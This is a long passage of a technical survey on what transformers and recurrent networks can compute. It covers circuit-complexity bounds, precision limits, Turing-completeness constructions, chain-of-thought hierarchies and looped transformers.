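TC0 is only an upper bound on what transformers can compute, so there may be problems in TC0 that they cannot solve. A transformer has one vector for each token, so a short input leaves little room for intermediate results. Designers can add room by appending pause tokens, which are filler symbols such as "..." that carry no information. The network processes them in parallel with the rest of the input, so they make the computation wider without making it deeper.

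*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) proves that transformers with polynomially many pause tokens reach the upper bounds, computing exactly AC0 at constant precision and exactly TC0 at logarithmic precision, with vectors whose length grows only logarithmically. In the construction, each pause token represents a gate or a wire of the circuit, and its position vector encodes what it connects to. Two transformer layers simulate one layer of gates. In the first, the wire tokens copy the values of earlier gates, and in the second, each gate token combines the values from its own wires.

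At constant precision, London and Kanade prove that padding the input with pause tokens helps. Without these tokens, a circuit whose size is bounded by some fixed power of the input length n can simulate the transformer, and some functions in non-uniform AC0 need more gates than that. For uniform families, they prove a gain only at a fixed depth and only with more than polynomially many pause tokens. At logarithmic precision they cannot prove any gain, because the best general lower bounds on the number of wires in a threshold circuit are only slightly larger than n, whereas a circuit that simulates attention needs at least n² wires.

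Wider vectors can replace the padding. Li and colleagues show that transformers reach all of non-uniform AC0 or TC0 without blank tokens if vector length can grow polynomially.

The AC0 result depends on what happens when a total becomes too large. London and Kanade assume that it stops at the largest representable number, as it does in many compressed networks. If it wraps around to zero instead, a one-bit total of the input bits is their parity, so the network is no longer confined to AC0. They also find that compressing only the weights to a few bits need not lower the network's class below TC0 if the numbers the network computes from the input keep logarithmic precision and the feed-forward part can still test thresholds exactly.

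*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) uses a different method, based on logic, to show that fixed-depth transformers with padding can solve every problem in uniform TC0. Each such problem corresponds to a formula about positions in the input, such as "for most pairs of positions i and j, the tokens at i and j are the same". If the formula has k variables and the input has length n, the construction appends n^k blank tokens, one for each way of assigning positions to the variables. Each blank token computes whether the formula holds for its own assignment, starting with the innermost parts. To evaluate "for most i and j", a token attends to all the tokens that agree with it on the other variables and averages their results. The number of layers depends only on how deeply the formula is nested.

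In these constructions, a formula with three variables on an input of 1,000 tokens needs a billion blank tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal also use an idealized form of attention that averages over the highest-scoring positions and ignores all others. Softmax can approximate this closely at any fixed input length, but the approximation fails as the input grows.

A transformer can also evaluate a circuit described in its prompt. In their 2022 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer with 2d layers that can evaluate any threshold circuit of depth d when the input includes the circuit's wiring diagram. A 12-layer network with the right weights could therefore evaluate any threshold circuit of depth six. Evaluating circuits of arbitrary depth is as hard as any problem in P, so a fixed-depth network can't do it in a single pass unless TC0 equals P.

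### Majority, parity and shuffling

A transformer can compute majority in a single attention step. If the last position weights all n bits equally, their average exceeds one half exactly when most of them are 1. The network needs about log n bits of precision to tell a bare majority from a tie. At constant precision, no family of fixed-depth transformers can compute majority at every length, because majority is not in AC0.

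The same result holds for parity, and a transformer with logarithmic precision can compute it using one pause token per input bit. Pause token j attends to the whole input and outputs 1 if it contains at least j ones, and 0 otherwise. The last position adds these outputs with alternating signs. For the input 1011, the outputs are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the number of ones is odd. The section on experiments discusses whether training finds such weights.

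The third problem is to compose a long list of permutations of five objects, which is complete for NC1. A single pass at constant precision provably cannot do this, because parity is a special case of it. Each 1 in a string of bits can be represented by the permutation that swaps the first two objects and also the third and fourth, and each 0 by the permutation that leaves everything in place. Composing the whole list then returns the objects to their original order exactly when the number of ones is even.

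At logarithmic precision, there is no unconditional proof that a single pass cannot compose the permutations, so Li and colleagues have to assume that TC0 differs from NC1. Chiang points out that the same assumption is needed to show that a single pass cannot evaluate logical formulas made up of 0, 1, AND, OR and NOT. A transformer can check that the brackets in such a formula match, but deciding whether the formula is true is NC1-complete.

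Some other limits depend on the weaker assumption that TC0 differs from P. One example is satisfiability for Horn clauses, which are rules of the form "if these facts hold, then so does that one". At least one limit needs no assumption. The permanent of a matrix is a sum of products, one for each way of choosing a single entry from every row and column. Merrill and Sabharwal cite Eric Allender's 1999 theorem that the permanent is not in TC0 under a strict form of uniformity. Their own 2022 bound uses a looser form, but Chiang's bound uses the strict one. Allender's theorem and Chiang's bound together imply that no single pass with polynomial precision can compute the permanent of every matrix.

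| Problem | Constant precision | Logarithmic precision |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Impossible | Possible |
| Parity | Impossible | Possible |
| Composing permutations of five objects | Impossible | Impossible if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Truth of a formula without variables | Impossible | Impossible if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Horn-clause satisfiability | Impossible | Impossible if TC0 ≠ P |
| Permanent of a matrix | Impossible | Impossible |

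"Impossible" in this table means that no fixed-depth transformer solves the problem correctly at every input length. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that their results are asymptotic and a network may still solve small instances of all these problems.

A transformer of fixed depth can compose quite long lists of permutations. It can use the same tree of pairs as a circuit of logarithmic depth, with one layer for each level. Combining two permutations takes only 125 simple checks, each of the form "the first moves object i to place j, and the second moves whatever is in place j to place k". Ten layers are enough for 1,024 permutations, the length of GPT-2's window, and GPT-2 has 12 layers. Twenty layers would be enough for a million. So even if TC0 differs from NC1, that alone doesn't prevent a network of ordinary depth from composing every list that fits in its window.

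### Whether TC0 differs from NC1

Whether TC0 differs from NC1 still appears to be open in early December 2026. Because NC1 lies inside P, a proof that they differ would also show that TC0 differs from P, which Kolaitis and Sengupta listed as open in August. The closest entries in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), the catalogue of the October manuscripts, concern other classes. One gives a bound for depth-three circuits, and another proves that a quantum counterpart of AC0 cannot compute parity.

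Two larger results came later in the autumn, but neither settles whether TC0 and NC1 are different. OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, the subject of Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), provides a faster algorithm for the logic problem 3-SAT. Separating TC0 from NC1 instead requires a proof that small, constant-depth threshold circuits cannot compute some function in NC1. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November, which Fortnow discussed in *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026), do establish a limit on circuits, but only on circuits that add and multiply exact numbers. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, and even P ≠ NP would not separate TC0 from NC1, because both classes lie inside P.

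The padding theorems show why an unconditional limit for transformers is so hard to prove. Since padded transformers with logarithmic precision compute exactly TC0, proving that they cannot compose permutations would also prove that TC0 differs from NC1. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that if a transformer trained on an NC1-complete problem generalized perfectly to harder instances, that would be a hint, though not a proof, that the classes are equal.

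### The effect of a single bit of precision

Complexity classes are too coarse to distinguish a network that uses 8-bit numbers from one that uses 16-bit numbers. Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman (2026), in *Every Bit Counts*, found a task where a single bit of precision determines whether a small transformer can succeed. The network receives two strings of m bits, with m odd, and must report whether they are equal. A transformer with one layer and one attention head (a single copy of the attention mechanism), whose values are single numbers, needs exactly (m + 1)/2 bits of fixed-point precision. For example, it can compare 15-bit strings with 8 bits of precision but not with 7.

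A counting argument explains why 7 bits fail. The last position receives information about the strings through two sums, the weighted sum of the values and the total of the weights, by which it divides. The first string contributes a 7-bit number to each sum, which allows 2^14 different contributions. There are 2^15 possible strings, so two of them must make the same contribution. The network then gives the same output for both and cannot be right in every case. With 8 bits, the network can use one sum to compare the first halves of the strings and the other to compare the second halves.

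The exact threshold depends on the first string, read as a binary number, being no larger than the second, and on an input layout that repeats some bits and adds placeholder zeros. With a plainer layout, Chakrabarti and colleagues show only that p bits are enough for strings of 2p − 3 bits and that p − 2 bits are too few.

They also trained one-layer networks with two heads on the task and then reduced the precision. For strings of 100 bits, average accuracy fell from 100% with 32-bit floating-point numbers to 94% with 8-bit integers and 59% with 4-bit integers, where guessing gives 50%. Results varied widely between training runs. By their formula, a network of this size with 8-bit precision can pass on only 80 bits of information, so it cannot be right on every pair of 100-bit strings. It was still right on most test pairs, so a proof that a network must fail on some input may be a poor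 guide to its average performance.

The same formula gives a much higher limit for larger networks. It multiplies the number of heads by the precision and by one more than the number of values per head. GPT-2 has 12 heads of 64 values in each layer, which at 16-bit precision gives 12 × 65 × 16, or 12,480 bits. Half of its window holds 512 tokens of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits, so the bound doesn't rule out a single layer of GPT-2's size comparing the two halves. Chakrabarti and colleagues have no comparable trade-off for several layers and write that such lower bounds appear to be far beyond current techniques.

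### Sixteen-bit numbers and a million tokens

A context of about a million tokens has 2^20 positions, so an address needs 20 bits. A 16-bit number has at most 65,536 values, which is too few, but a vector can spread the address over several numbers. Suppose each position has a key of 20 numbers, each 1 or −1, that spell out its address in binary. A query with the same 20 numbers scores 20 against the right key and at most 18 against any other. If the network multiplies the scores by five before applying softmax, the right position gets about 99.9% of the weight, even among a million positions. Li and colleagues let the vectors grow with the logarithm of n so that every position can have a different code.

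Averaging over about a million (2^20) tokens is harder. Each token should get a weight of 1/2^20, which BF16 can represent exactly. But if the running total is also in BF16, it stops growing after 256 terms, so the weights add up to 1/4,096 instead of 1. Li and colleagues conclude that Llama 2, a 2023 Meta model that reads 4,096 tokens in BF16, cannot average uniformly over even 257 of them.

Hardware can avoid this by keeping the running total in 32 bits. The standard 32-bit format has 24 significant binary digits, enough to count exactly to about 16.8 million. But the network still loses precision when it rounds the final total to 16 bits before passing it on. Just above 524,288, the next number in BF16 is 4,096 larger, so rounding loses the last binary digit of the count, which determines the parity. The network can still compute majority if it counts each 1 as +1 and each 0 as −1, because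 rounding does not change the sign of the total.

A network of this kind falls between the two idealizations. Because its number format is fixed, the AC0 bound applies on long enough inputs, provided its sums round and overflow in the way Li and colleagues assume. For a context of a million tokens, though, its 32-bit totals are as exact as logarithmic precision requires, so TC0 is the safer basis for claims about what it cannot compute. Exact averages may also matter less for language than for the test problems. Li and colleagues take the success of Llama 2 as evidence that a language model can perform well without uniform attention.

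## How the Turing-completeness proofs work and what they assume

The limits in the previous section apply to a single pass. Proofs that neural networks are Turing-complete apply to networks that run in a loop for as many steps as a computation needs. These networks also need unlimited memory, although their number of parameters is fixed. Some proofs store this memory in the digits of the numbers inside the network, and others store it in the sequence of outputs that the network generates and reads back.

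### A stack stored in one number

In a recurrent network, the units feed their values back to each other at every step. *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) proves that such a network, with a fixed number of units, can simulate any Turing machine. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous values and clips it to the range from 0 to 1 using the function σ(x), which is 0 for x below 0, 1 for x above 1, and x in between. All weights and values are rational numbers.

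The simulation cuts the tape at the head and treats the two halves as stacks. A stack is a list of symbols that one can change only at the top, by pushing a symbol on or popping the top one off. When the head moves one cell, a symbol moves from one stack to the other.

Each stack fits into a single number. If the bits from the top down are b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, the number is

q = (2b₁ + 1)/4 + (2b₂ + 1)/4² + (2b₃ + 1)/4³ + …

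In base 4, a 0 on the stack becomes the digit 1, a 1 becomes the digit 3, and an empty stack is the number 0. Weighted sums and clipping are enough for every stack operation:

- The top bit is σ(4q − 2).
- The test for an empty stack is σ(4q), which is 0 if the stack is empty and 1 otherwise.
- Pushing a bit b changes q to q/4 + (2b + 1)/4.
- Popping the top bit b changes q to 4q − (2b + 1).

The stack 1, 0, 1 is encoded as 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64. To read its top, the network computes 4 × 55/64 − 2 = 1.4375, which σ clips to 1. Popping that 1 gives 4 × 55/64 − 3 = 7/16, which equals 1/4 + 3/16, the encoding of the remaining stack 0, 1.

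In Siegelmann and Sontag's code, a nonempty stack with 0 on top has a value q between 1/4 and 1/2, and one with 1 on top has a value between 3/4 and 1. The gap leaves room for σ(4q − 2) to rise continuously from 0 to 1. Ordinary binary would leave no gap. With enough 1s below a top 0, the value would come arbitrarily close to 1/2, while a stack with a single 1 would have the value 1/2 exactly, and no continuous function can output 0 just below 1/2 and 1 at 1/2.

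The network must also select which operation to apply, which would be easy if units could multiply. An earlier universal network by Pollack used multiplication, and Pollack conjectured that multiplication was necessary. Siegelmann and Sontag avoided it with a control unit c, which is 1 if the stack should pop its top bit b and 0 if it should stay the same. The new value of the stack is σ(4q − 2b + 3c − 4) + σ(q − c). When c is 1, the second term is 0 and the first is the popped stack; when c is 0, the first term is 0 and the second is q, the unchanged stack.

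By their count, 1,058 units are enough for a universal machine. The network takes 4T steps to simulate T steps of a Turing machine, plus time proportional to the length of the input. Because the network is universal, no algorithm can determine in every case whether a given unit will ever reach 0. If the units could output only 0 or 1, the network would have finitely many states and the question would be decidable, as the halting problem is for GPT-2 with a finite window.

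### How much tape fits in a hardware number

Each symbol takes one base-4 digit, or two bits. Floating-point numbers of 16, 32 and 64 bits have 11, 24 and 53 significant bits, so they can safely hold about 5, 12 and 26 symbols.

Pushing a sixth symbol can corrupt a stack stored as a 16-bit number. A stack of five 1s is stored exactly as 1,023/1,024. Pushing another 1 should give 4,095/4,096, but this is halfway between two neighboring 16-bit numbers, 2,047/2,048 and 1, and standard rounding gives 1. The top symbol still reads as 1, but popping it gives 4 × 1 − 3 = 1, so the stack never empties, however many times the network pops it. If a six-symbol stack has a 1 on top and a 0 at the bottom, rounding deletes the 0.

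Balcázar, Gavaldà and colleagues, in *Some Structural Complexity Aspects of Neural Computation*, made the connection between precision and memory exact. For any memory limit S at least as large as the input length, a Turing machine can solve a problem with memory proportional to S exactly when some recurrent network with rational weights can solve it with numbers of length proportional to S. They also observed that arithmetic hardware seldom handles more than 64 bits. Longer numbers require software that stores the digits in the computer's ordinary memory. That memory then serves as the tape, and the 1,058 units only read it indirectly.

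### Real weights and P/poly

Any rational weight has a finite description. In *Analog computation Via Neural Networks*, Siegelmann and Sontag then allowed arbitrary real weights, which made the networks more powerful than Turing machines. In polynomial time, these networks solve exactly the problems in P/poly, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuit families can solve, including non-uniform families. In exponential time, they can solve every yes-or-no problem about strings of bits.

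A network with one irrational weight can solve the undecidable problem from the first section, in which the answer for any input of length n is whether machine n halts on a blank tape. The weight stores all the answers as an endless stack of symbols h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, where hₙ is 1 if machine n halts and 0 if it doesn't. On an input of length n, the network copies the weight, pops n − 1 symbols and reads hₙ.

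In the general proof, Siegelmann and Sontag similarly write the wiring diagrams of a whole circuit family into the base-9 digits of one weight, with the digit 8 marking where each circuit begins. A network of 16 units counts the markers until it reaches the circuit for the input's length, and fewer than a thousand additional units evaluate that circuit.

For the converse, they show that small errors grow by at most a constant factor per step. A run of T steps therefore depends only on the first O(T) bits of each weight, and a polynomial-size circuit can contain those bits as constants. So the extra power comes from information that someone would have to put into the weights. Balcázar and colleagues refine this into a hierarchy between P and P/poly, in which networks can solve more problems if their weights are harder to describe.

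A digital computer stores every weight in finitely many bits, so training on one cannot produce such a weight. Siegelmann and Sontag defend real weights as a model of analog systems, whose long-run behavior may depend on physical constants that nobody can measure exactly. They also point out that a run of any given length can tolerate some small error, but the error their proof allows shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. In the halting example, reading the thousandth answer requires a weight correct to about 2,000 bits, or 600 decimal digits, which is far more precise than any physical measurement.

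### One generated vector per machine step

Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019) gave the first widely used proof for transformers in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*. Their network has an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which generates vectors one at a time and can attend to all the earlier ones. To simulate a Turing machine with |Q| states and |Σ| symbols, the network needs one encoder layer, three decoder layers and vectors of 2|Q| + 4|Σ| + 11 numbers. The parity machine from the first section has three symbols and three states, counting the halting state, so vectors of 29 numbers are enough.

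Each generated vector records the machine's state and the symbol under its head at one step. The decoder computes the next vector as follows:

1. The first layer looks up the rule for the current state and symbol, which gives the next state, the symbol to write and the direction to move.
2. The second layer averages all the moves so far, counting a move to the right as +1 and a move to the left as −1. The sum of the moves is the position of the head, so the average determines that position once the network knows how many steps there have been.
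3. The third layer finds the most recent step at which the head was on the cell it has now reached, and copies the symbol that the machine wrote there. If the head has never been there, the network takes the symbol from the input or, beyond the end of the input, a blank.

Chiang, Rawski and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers and Turing Machines*, lecture slides on this proof, give explicit formulas for a version without a separate encoder. Each position i comes with the numbers 1/(i + 1), 1, i and i². Let h be the cell where the head is now, and let g be the cell that the machine wrote on in the action recorded at position j. The attention score for position j is

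2hg − g² + j/(2(i + 1)).

The first two terms sum to h² − (h − g)², which is largest when g is the right cell and at least 1 smaller for any other cell. The last term is at most 1/2, so it cannot raise a wrong cell's score above the right cell's, but among several writes to the right cell it gives the latest the highest score.

In the example, the machine writes on cells 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0 and then returns to cell 1. For these writes, the first two terms of the score come to 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0. The last term breaks the tie between the second and fourth writes in favor of the fourth, so the network copies the "x" from that step.

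For this to work, the position with the highest score must get all the attention, however small its lead. Pérez and colleagues therefore replaced softmax with the idealized rule from the previous section, which averages over only the highest-scoring positions. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) credits them with introducing this rule, now known as average-hard attention. *Attention is Turing Complete* (Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic, 2021), which gives a longer version of the proof, calls the rule crucial.

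In the proof, the sequence of vectors is a log of everything the machine has done, and attention reconstructs from it the one cell that the machine needs. No single vector contains the tape. The 2021 version requires each output to come from a finite alphabet, so an output could not hold a growing tape. The papers' abstracts are therefore misleading when they attribute the result to the network's "internal dense representations", in the tradition of Siegelmann and Sontag.

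The network does need precise numbers for its position codes. Pérez and colleagues prove that without such codes, a transformer's output depends only on the proportion of each symbol in the input. Such a transformer could tell whether a string has more a's than b's, but not whether the number of a's is even. Fixed precision allows only finitely many position codes, which has the same effect as enlarging the alphabet. Pérez and colleagues therefore conclude that a fixed-precision transformer is not Turing-complete.

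*Big Bird* (2020) extends the proof to transformers whose positions attend to only some of the others. It calls arbitrary precision its "one unrealistic assumption" and says that transformers would otherwise be bounded finite-state machines. At fixed precision, that is true of a recurrent network with a fixed number of units, but a transformer that keeps everything it has generated has more possible states as the text grows. Fixed precision limits such a transformer because it can't tell all the positions apart once the text is long enough.

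Bhattamishra, Patel and Goyal published a different proof in 2020, in which the transformer simulates a recurrent network. At each step, the decoder outputs the values of all the recurrent network's units, and the next step takes that vector as input. The proof is simpler because Siegelmann and Sontag had already shown how a recurrent network can simulate a Turing machine. But it again stores the tape in the digits of a few numbers, which the network must pass forward without rounding. A language model that passes forward only a token would lose those numbers.

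### Precision as tape and precision as address

The two transformer proofs need very different amounts of precision. Suppose a machine runs for a million steps and fills a million cells. The proof that stores the tape in the digits of numbers needs about two million bits in total for its two stacks. In Chiang and colleagues' version of the other proof, the largest position code is the square of the position, i², which takes 40 bits. The attention score takes about 61 bits, because it adds differences as small as one two-millionth to numbers as large as 10¹². Doubling the run to two million steps adds three bits to the score, but if the machine also fills twice as many cells, the stacks need another two million bits.

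A proof that uses a number as the tape needs precision that grows with the computation's memory. It has little bearing on a real network, because a 16-bit number holds only five symbols. A proof that uses a number as an address needs precision that grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A few dozen bits are enough for any practical run, so this kind of proof comes much closer to describing a possible computer, provided that the whole sequence stays available.

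An address can be too long for the hardware's number format. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) argue that rounding can break earlier logarithmic-precision constructions at small context lengths, even with 32-bit numbers. They also use softmax, which would need ever larger weights to separate the nearly equal scores in the earlier constructions.

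Their own construction spreads each address over many coordinates, whose values are only −1, 0 and 1. The model periodically writes out the head's position in binary, and successive layers then add the moves made since. To find the latest write to a cell, the network does a binary search over earlier positions, determining one bit of the address at a time. They calculate that 16-bit BF16 rounding is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. However, the network's depth and width must grow with the logarithm of the longest run it has to handle.

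In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) kept the network's size fixed and still used softmax. Their construction counts tokens, which is enough if the input is a single repeated letter. For arbitrary inputs, they had to add position codes that depend on the distance between tokens. According to Brösamle and Eckstein's comparison, simulating T steps takes a number of tokens exponential in T and precision proportional to T. This precision fits the rule for addresses, although it looks like precision used as tape, because the logarithm of an exponential number of tokens is proportional to T.

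| Proof | Precision for T machine steps | Location of the memory | Network steps | Departures from standard networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siegelmann and Sontag | Proportional to the tape used | Digits of two numbers | 4T, plus reading the input | Recurrent; exact rational arithmetic |
| Pérez and colleagues | Logarithmic in T | Sequence of outputs | About T, plus reading the input | Hard attention; exact position codes; deeper feed-forward parts |
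| Bhattamishra and colleagues | Proportional to the tape used | Digits of the vector fed back | Proportional to T | Hard attention; unrounded vectors in place of tokens |
| Jiang and colleagues | Proportional to T | Sequence of outputs | Exponential in T | Precision beyond any hardware format; added distance codes |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | Logarithm of the logarithm of T | Sequence of outputs | Proportional to T, plus input length | Depth and width grow with the logarithm of the time limit |

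The first four proofs in the table also assume an unlimited number of steps. Brösamle and Eckstein instead build each network for a given time limit, and a longer limit requires a larger network. Pérez and colleagues define a network as accepting an input if its r-th output is an accepting one for some number r, however large. If r has a limit, the network is a circuit again. Siegelmann and Sontag point out that N units running for T steps amount to a circuit of NT gates, each computing a clipped sum, with the same weights in every layer.

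The proofs that store the tape in the token sequence also require a context window long enough to hold the whole run, because the most recent write to a tape cell may be anywhere in that run. With GPT-2's window of 1,024 tokens, the simulation would start to lose parts of the tape after about a thousand steps.

Finally, these proofs show only that suitable weights exist. The weights are chosen by hand, and Pérez and colleagues write that Turing-completeness does not ensure that a network can learn algorithms in practice.

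### One network at fixed precision

In every row of the table, the network, its precision, or both change as T grows. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) proves that a fixed transformer with fixed precision cannot reproduce a large class of Turing machines, however much intermediate text it generates.

The theorem depends on three definitions. First, a transformer "memorizes" a machine if its final output matches the machine's on every input for which the machine halts. The intermediate text can be anything, but the same network must handle inputs of all lengths. Second, a transformer has "q-precision" if it keeps q decimal places of every number and treats anything above 10^q as infinite. Third, a machine is "non-converging" if there are strings x, y and z such that it halts on x followed by any number of copies of y and then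 z, and gives a different output for each number of copies. The paper's example is a machine that evaluates arithmetic expressions, but a machine that copies its input is also non-converging.

The proof compares two inputs, one of which has C more copies of y than the other. These transformers encode the distance between two tokens as a set of angles, and with q decimal places, the angles repeat every C positions. If there are enough copies, each extra token therefore has more than 10^(2q) counterparts with the same content and the same distance code. Softmax assigns each token a positive number, which may round to zero. An extra token that gets zero has no effect. If it gets a positive number after rounding, that number and those of its counterparts are each at least 10^(−q), so their total exceeds 10^q and becomes infinite. Dividing by it turns every attention weight into zero. The extra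 copies make no difference in either case, so the model generates the same text for both inputs, but the machine's outputs differ.

The proof relies heavily on how it treats overflow. With three decimal places, the largest number is 1,000, so an attention head that weights 1,001 tokens equally outputs zero. Real hardware typically computes the softmax total in 32-bit floating point, where the total would stop growing long before it overflowed. A similar failure seems likely there, but this proof doesn't establish it.

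The inputs also have to be extremely long. With three decimal places, C can be as large as 6,282, the number of thousandths in 2 × 3.141. For a network with 12 layers, the proof then guarantees a failure only after about 75 billion copies of y. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a model that handles every input of up to a million tokens correctly.

The definition of "non-converging" excludes every machine that outputs only yes or no, because such a machine cannot produce infinitely many different outputs. Yet Pérez and colleagues define Turing-completeness in terms of yes-or-no problems. The proof still covers many of these problems, because it shows that from some point on, adding C copies never changes the output, so the answers must eventually repeat in a cycle. Therefore, no fixed-precision transformer of this kind can decide, for strings of every length, whether the number of ones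 is a power of two, which is the task of the example machine in Chiang and colleagues' slides. The argument doesn't rule out computing parity, because its answers repeat with period two.

Qiao and colleagues contrast their result with earlier proofs that, by their account, allow a different network for each input length. They include Pérez and colleagues in this group, which seems wrong because in that construction the size of the vectors depends only on the simulated machine, and one set of weights works for every input, though the precision grows. Qiao and colleagues also cite a 2025 proof by Li and Wang that transformers of constant size are Turing-complete under suitable assumptions, so the theorem does not limit every model that might be called a fixed-precision transformer.

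Qiao and colleagues also show that even a single softmax transformer with unlimited precision is restricted when the score of each token it generates must exceed the next-highest score by some fixed margin. In their model the attention scores have an upper limit, so no position in an input of length n can get more than a constant times 1/n of the attention. The effect of changing one input token then shrinks almost in proportion to 1/n, and for long inputs it is too small to overcome the margin. Such a transformer again can't do arithmetic, because changing one digit can change the answer. The construction in Chiang and colleagues' slides avoids this restriction by using hard attention and position codes that grow without bound.

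Qiao and colleagues leave open whether a transformer with exact numbers and no margin requirement is Turing-complete. Brösamle and Eckstein describe Jiang and colleagues' theorem as the only result they know of that proves a softmax transformer Turing-complete when it stays the same for all inputs. If they are right, such a transformer is Turing-complete for at least one choice of position codes, though the construction uses exponentially many tokens.

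## Adding steps and memory through generated tokens, loops and external storage

A single pass is limited because the number of layers is fixed. A model that generates text runs those layers again for every token, and each run can use the tokens from earlier runs as input. The network then acts as a Turing machine's rule table, which determines one step at a time, and the text acts as the tape. Each step can still be described as a circuit, but the power of the whole system also depends on how many steps it takes and how much text it can keep.

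In a simple case, a model can compute the parity of a string of bits by writing the parity so far after each bit. For the input 1011, it writes 1, 1, 0 and 1. Each new token depends only on the previous parity and the next input bit, so a few layers are enough however long the input is. A model can compose a list of permutations of five objects in the same way, by writing a token for the arrangement reached so far after each permutation. Composing the list in a single pass requires either more layers for longer lists or a shortcut that most theorists believe does not exist.

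### The number of generated tokens as a resource

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, measure a transformer's power by the number of tokens t it generates on an input of length n. They prove that a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine by generating t tokens. Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate the transformer in about t² + n² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, or with memory proportional to t + log n. The time bound is quadratic because each position attends to all earlier ones. The memory bound is lower because the machine can store only the generated tokens and recompute everything else.

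Their construction averages the past head movements to find the current tape cell, as Pérez and colleagues' proof does, and then looks for the last write to that cell. The average for a given cell depends on the number of steps, so cell 3 gives 0.3 after ten steps but 0.06 after fifty. The network pairs each average with 1 divided by the number of steps, which gives (0.3, 0.1) and (0.06, 0.02). Both pairs point in the same direction as (3, 1). Layer normalization, a standard operation that rescales a vector to a fixed length, makes them identical, so attention can match them without special position codes. The construction still assumes logarithmic precision, hard attention and a slightly generalized form of normalization.

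| Tokens generated | Example for n = 1,000 | Problems that transformers can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| Logarithmic in n | 10 | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | 1,000 | All that finite-state machines can solve, and none that need more than linear memory or roughly n² time |
| Polynomial in n | 1,000,000 (n²) | Exactly the problems in P |

Merrill and Sabharwal placed transformers with logarithmic chains of thought within logarithmic space. Kolaitis and Sengupta list the tighter bound in the table, and also report that at constant precision such chains leave the transformer within AC0. Short chains add little because a circuit can try all of them at once. With a vocabulary of two symbols, there are only n chains of log n tokens. The circuit checks in parallel whether each chain's tokens are the ones the network would have produced, and exactly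 one chain passes. A larger vocabulary raises the exponent of n, but the number of chains remains polynomial in n. With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ chains of ten tokens, too many to check in practice.

Claims that longer chains help with a particular problem usually depend on unproved assumptions, such as TC0 ≠ NC1. But the time bounds show without such assumptions that longer chains help with some problems. With t = 0, the bounds imply that a Turing machine can simulate a single unpadded pass in about n² steps. By the time hierarchy theorem, some problems that can be solved in n³ steps cannot be solved in about n². A transformer that generates n³ tokens can therefore solve some problem that no single unpadded pass can, even if TC0 equals P. The problems the theorem provides are artificial, and composing permutations is not one of them.

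Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove a much finer separation. If r(n) is at least n and reasonably well behaved, then for any ε > 0, transformers that generate r(n)^(1+ε) tokens can solve problems that transformers generating r(n) tokens cannot. For example, an increase from n to n^1.1 tokens is enough. For n = 1,000, that would be an increase from 1,000 to about 2,000 tokens, although the theorem applies only in the limit of long inputs.

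Comparing transformers with Turing machines gives only a coarse separation, because each translation back to a Turing machine raises the number of steps to a higher power. Le and colleagues refine it by appending blank symbols to the input, which makes the same number of generated tokens a smaller power of the input length. If extra tokens at one level did not let transformers solve more problems, this padding would extend that equivalence to ever larger numbers of tokens, until it contradicted the coarse separation.

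### One gate per token

Li and colleagues compare chains of thought with circuits rather than with Turing machines. They prove that with constant precision and vectors whose length grows with log n, a transformer that generates T tokens can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. Each token is essentially the output of one gate. For the input 1011, the twelve-gate parity circuit from the first section becomes the chain 1011 1100 1011, with four tokens for each exclusive-or and the answer as the last token.

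To produce a token, the network must identify the next gate and the earlier tokens that gate takes as inputs. The construction stores this wiring diagram in the position codes. Brösamle and Eckstein point out that the codes are therefore specific to the problem and that the number of parameters grows slightly faster than the length of the computation. With polynomially many tokens, such transformers can solve every problem in P/poly, including some undecidable ones, because a designer can put an unrelated circuit into the codes for each input length.

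This theorem, sometimes cited as evidence that chain of thought makes transformers universal, fits the circuit description equally well. The chain is a circuit written out one gate at a time, and a larger circuit needs a larger network. The theorem also shows how much depends on computing in sequence rather than on the power of each step. GPT-2 uses about 4 × 10¹¹ gates per token, but the proof needs each token to contribute only one.

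### Repeating the layers

A looped transformer repeats a block of its layers before producing output. Each repetition uses the same weights, so looping adds depth without adding parameters. In their 2025 paper on padding, Merrill and Sabharwal combine loops with a number of blank tokens polynomial in the input length n. They prove that if the number of repetitions grows with (log n)^d, for a fixed whole number d of at least 1, these transformers solve exactly the problems in uniform TC^d. This class is defined like TC0, except that circuit depth may grow with (log n)^d.

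The proof treats every such problem as circuit evaluation. The transformer rewrites the input as a circuit's wiring diagram, then uses the repetitions to work through the circuit's layers. If the number of repetitions can grow as any power of log n, the solvable problems are exactly those in NC, the class solved by polynomial-size circuits of depth at most some power of log n. Most theorists expect NC to be smaller than P.

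For an input of a million tokens, log n is about 20, so a looped transformer could compose a million permutations in roughly 20 repetitions, whereas the chain of thought above needs a million sequential passes. Loops also lose less information between steps. With GPT-2's dimensions, each position passes 12,288 bits from one repetition to the next, while a generated token carries only 16. However, a loop is limited to the positions it started with, while generated text can keep adding more.

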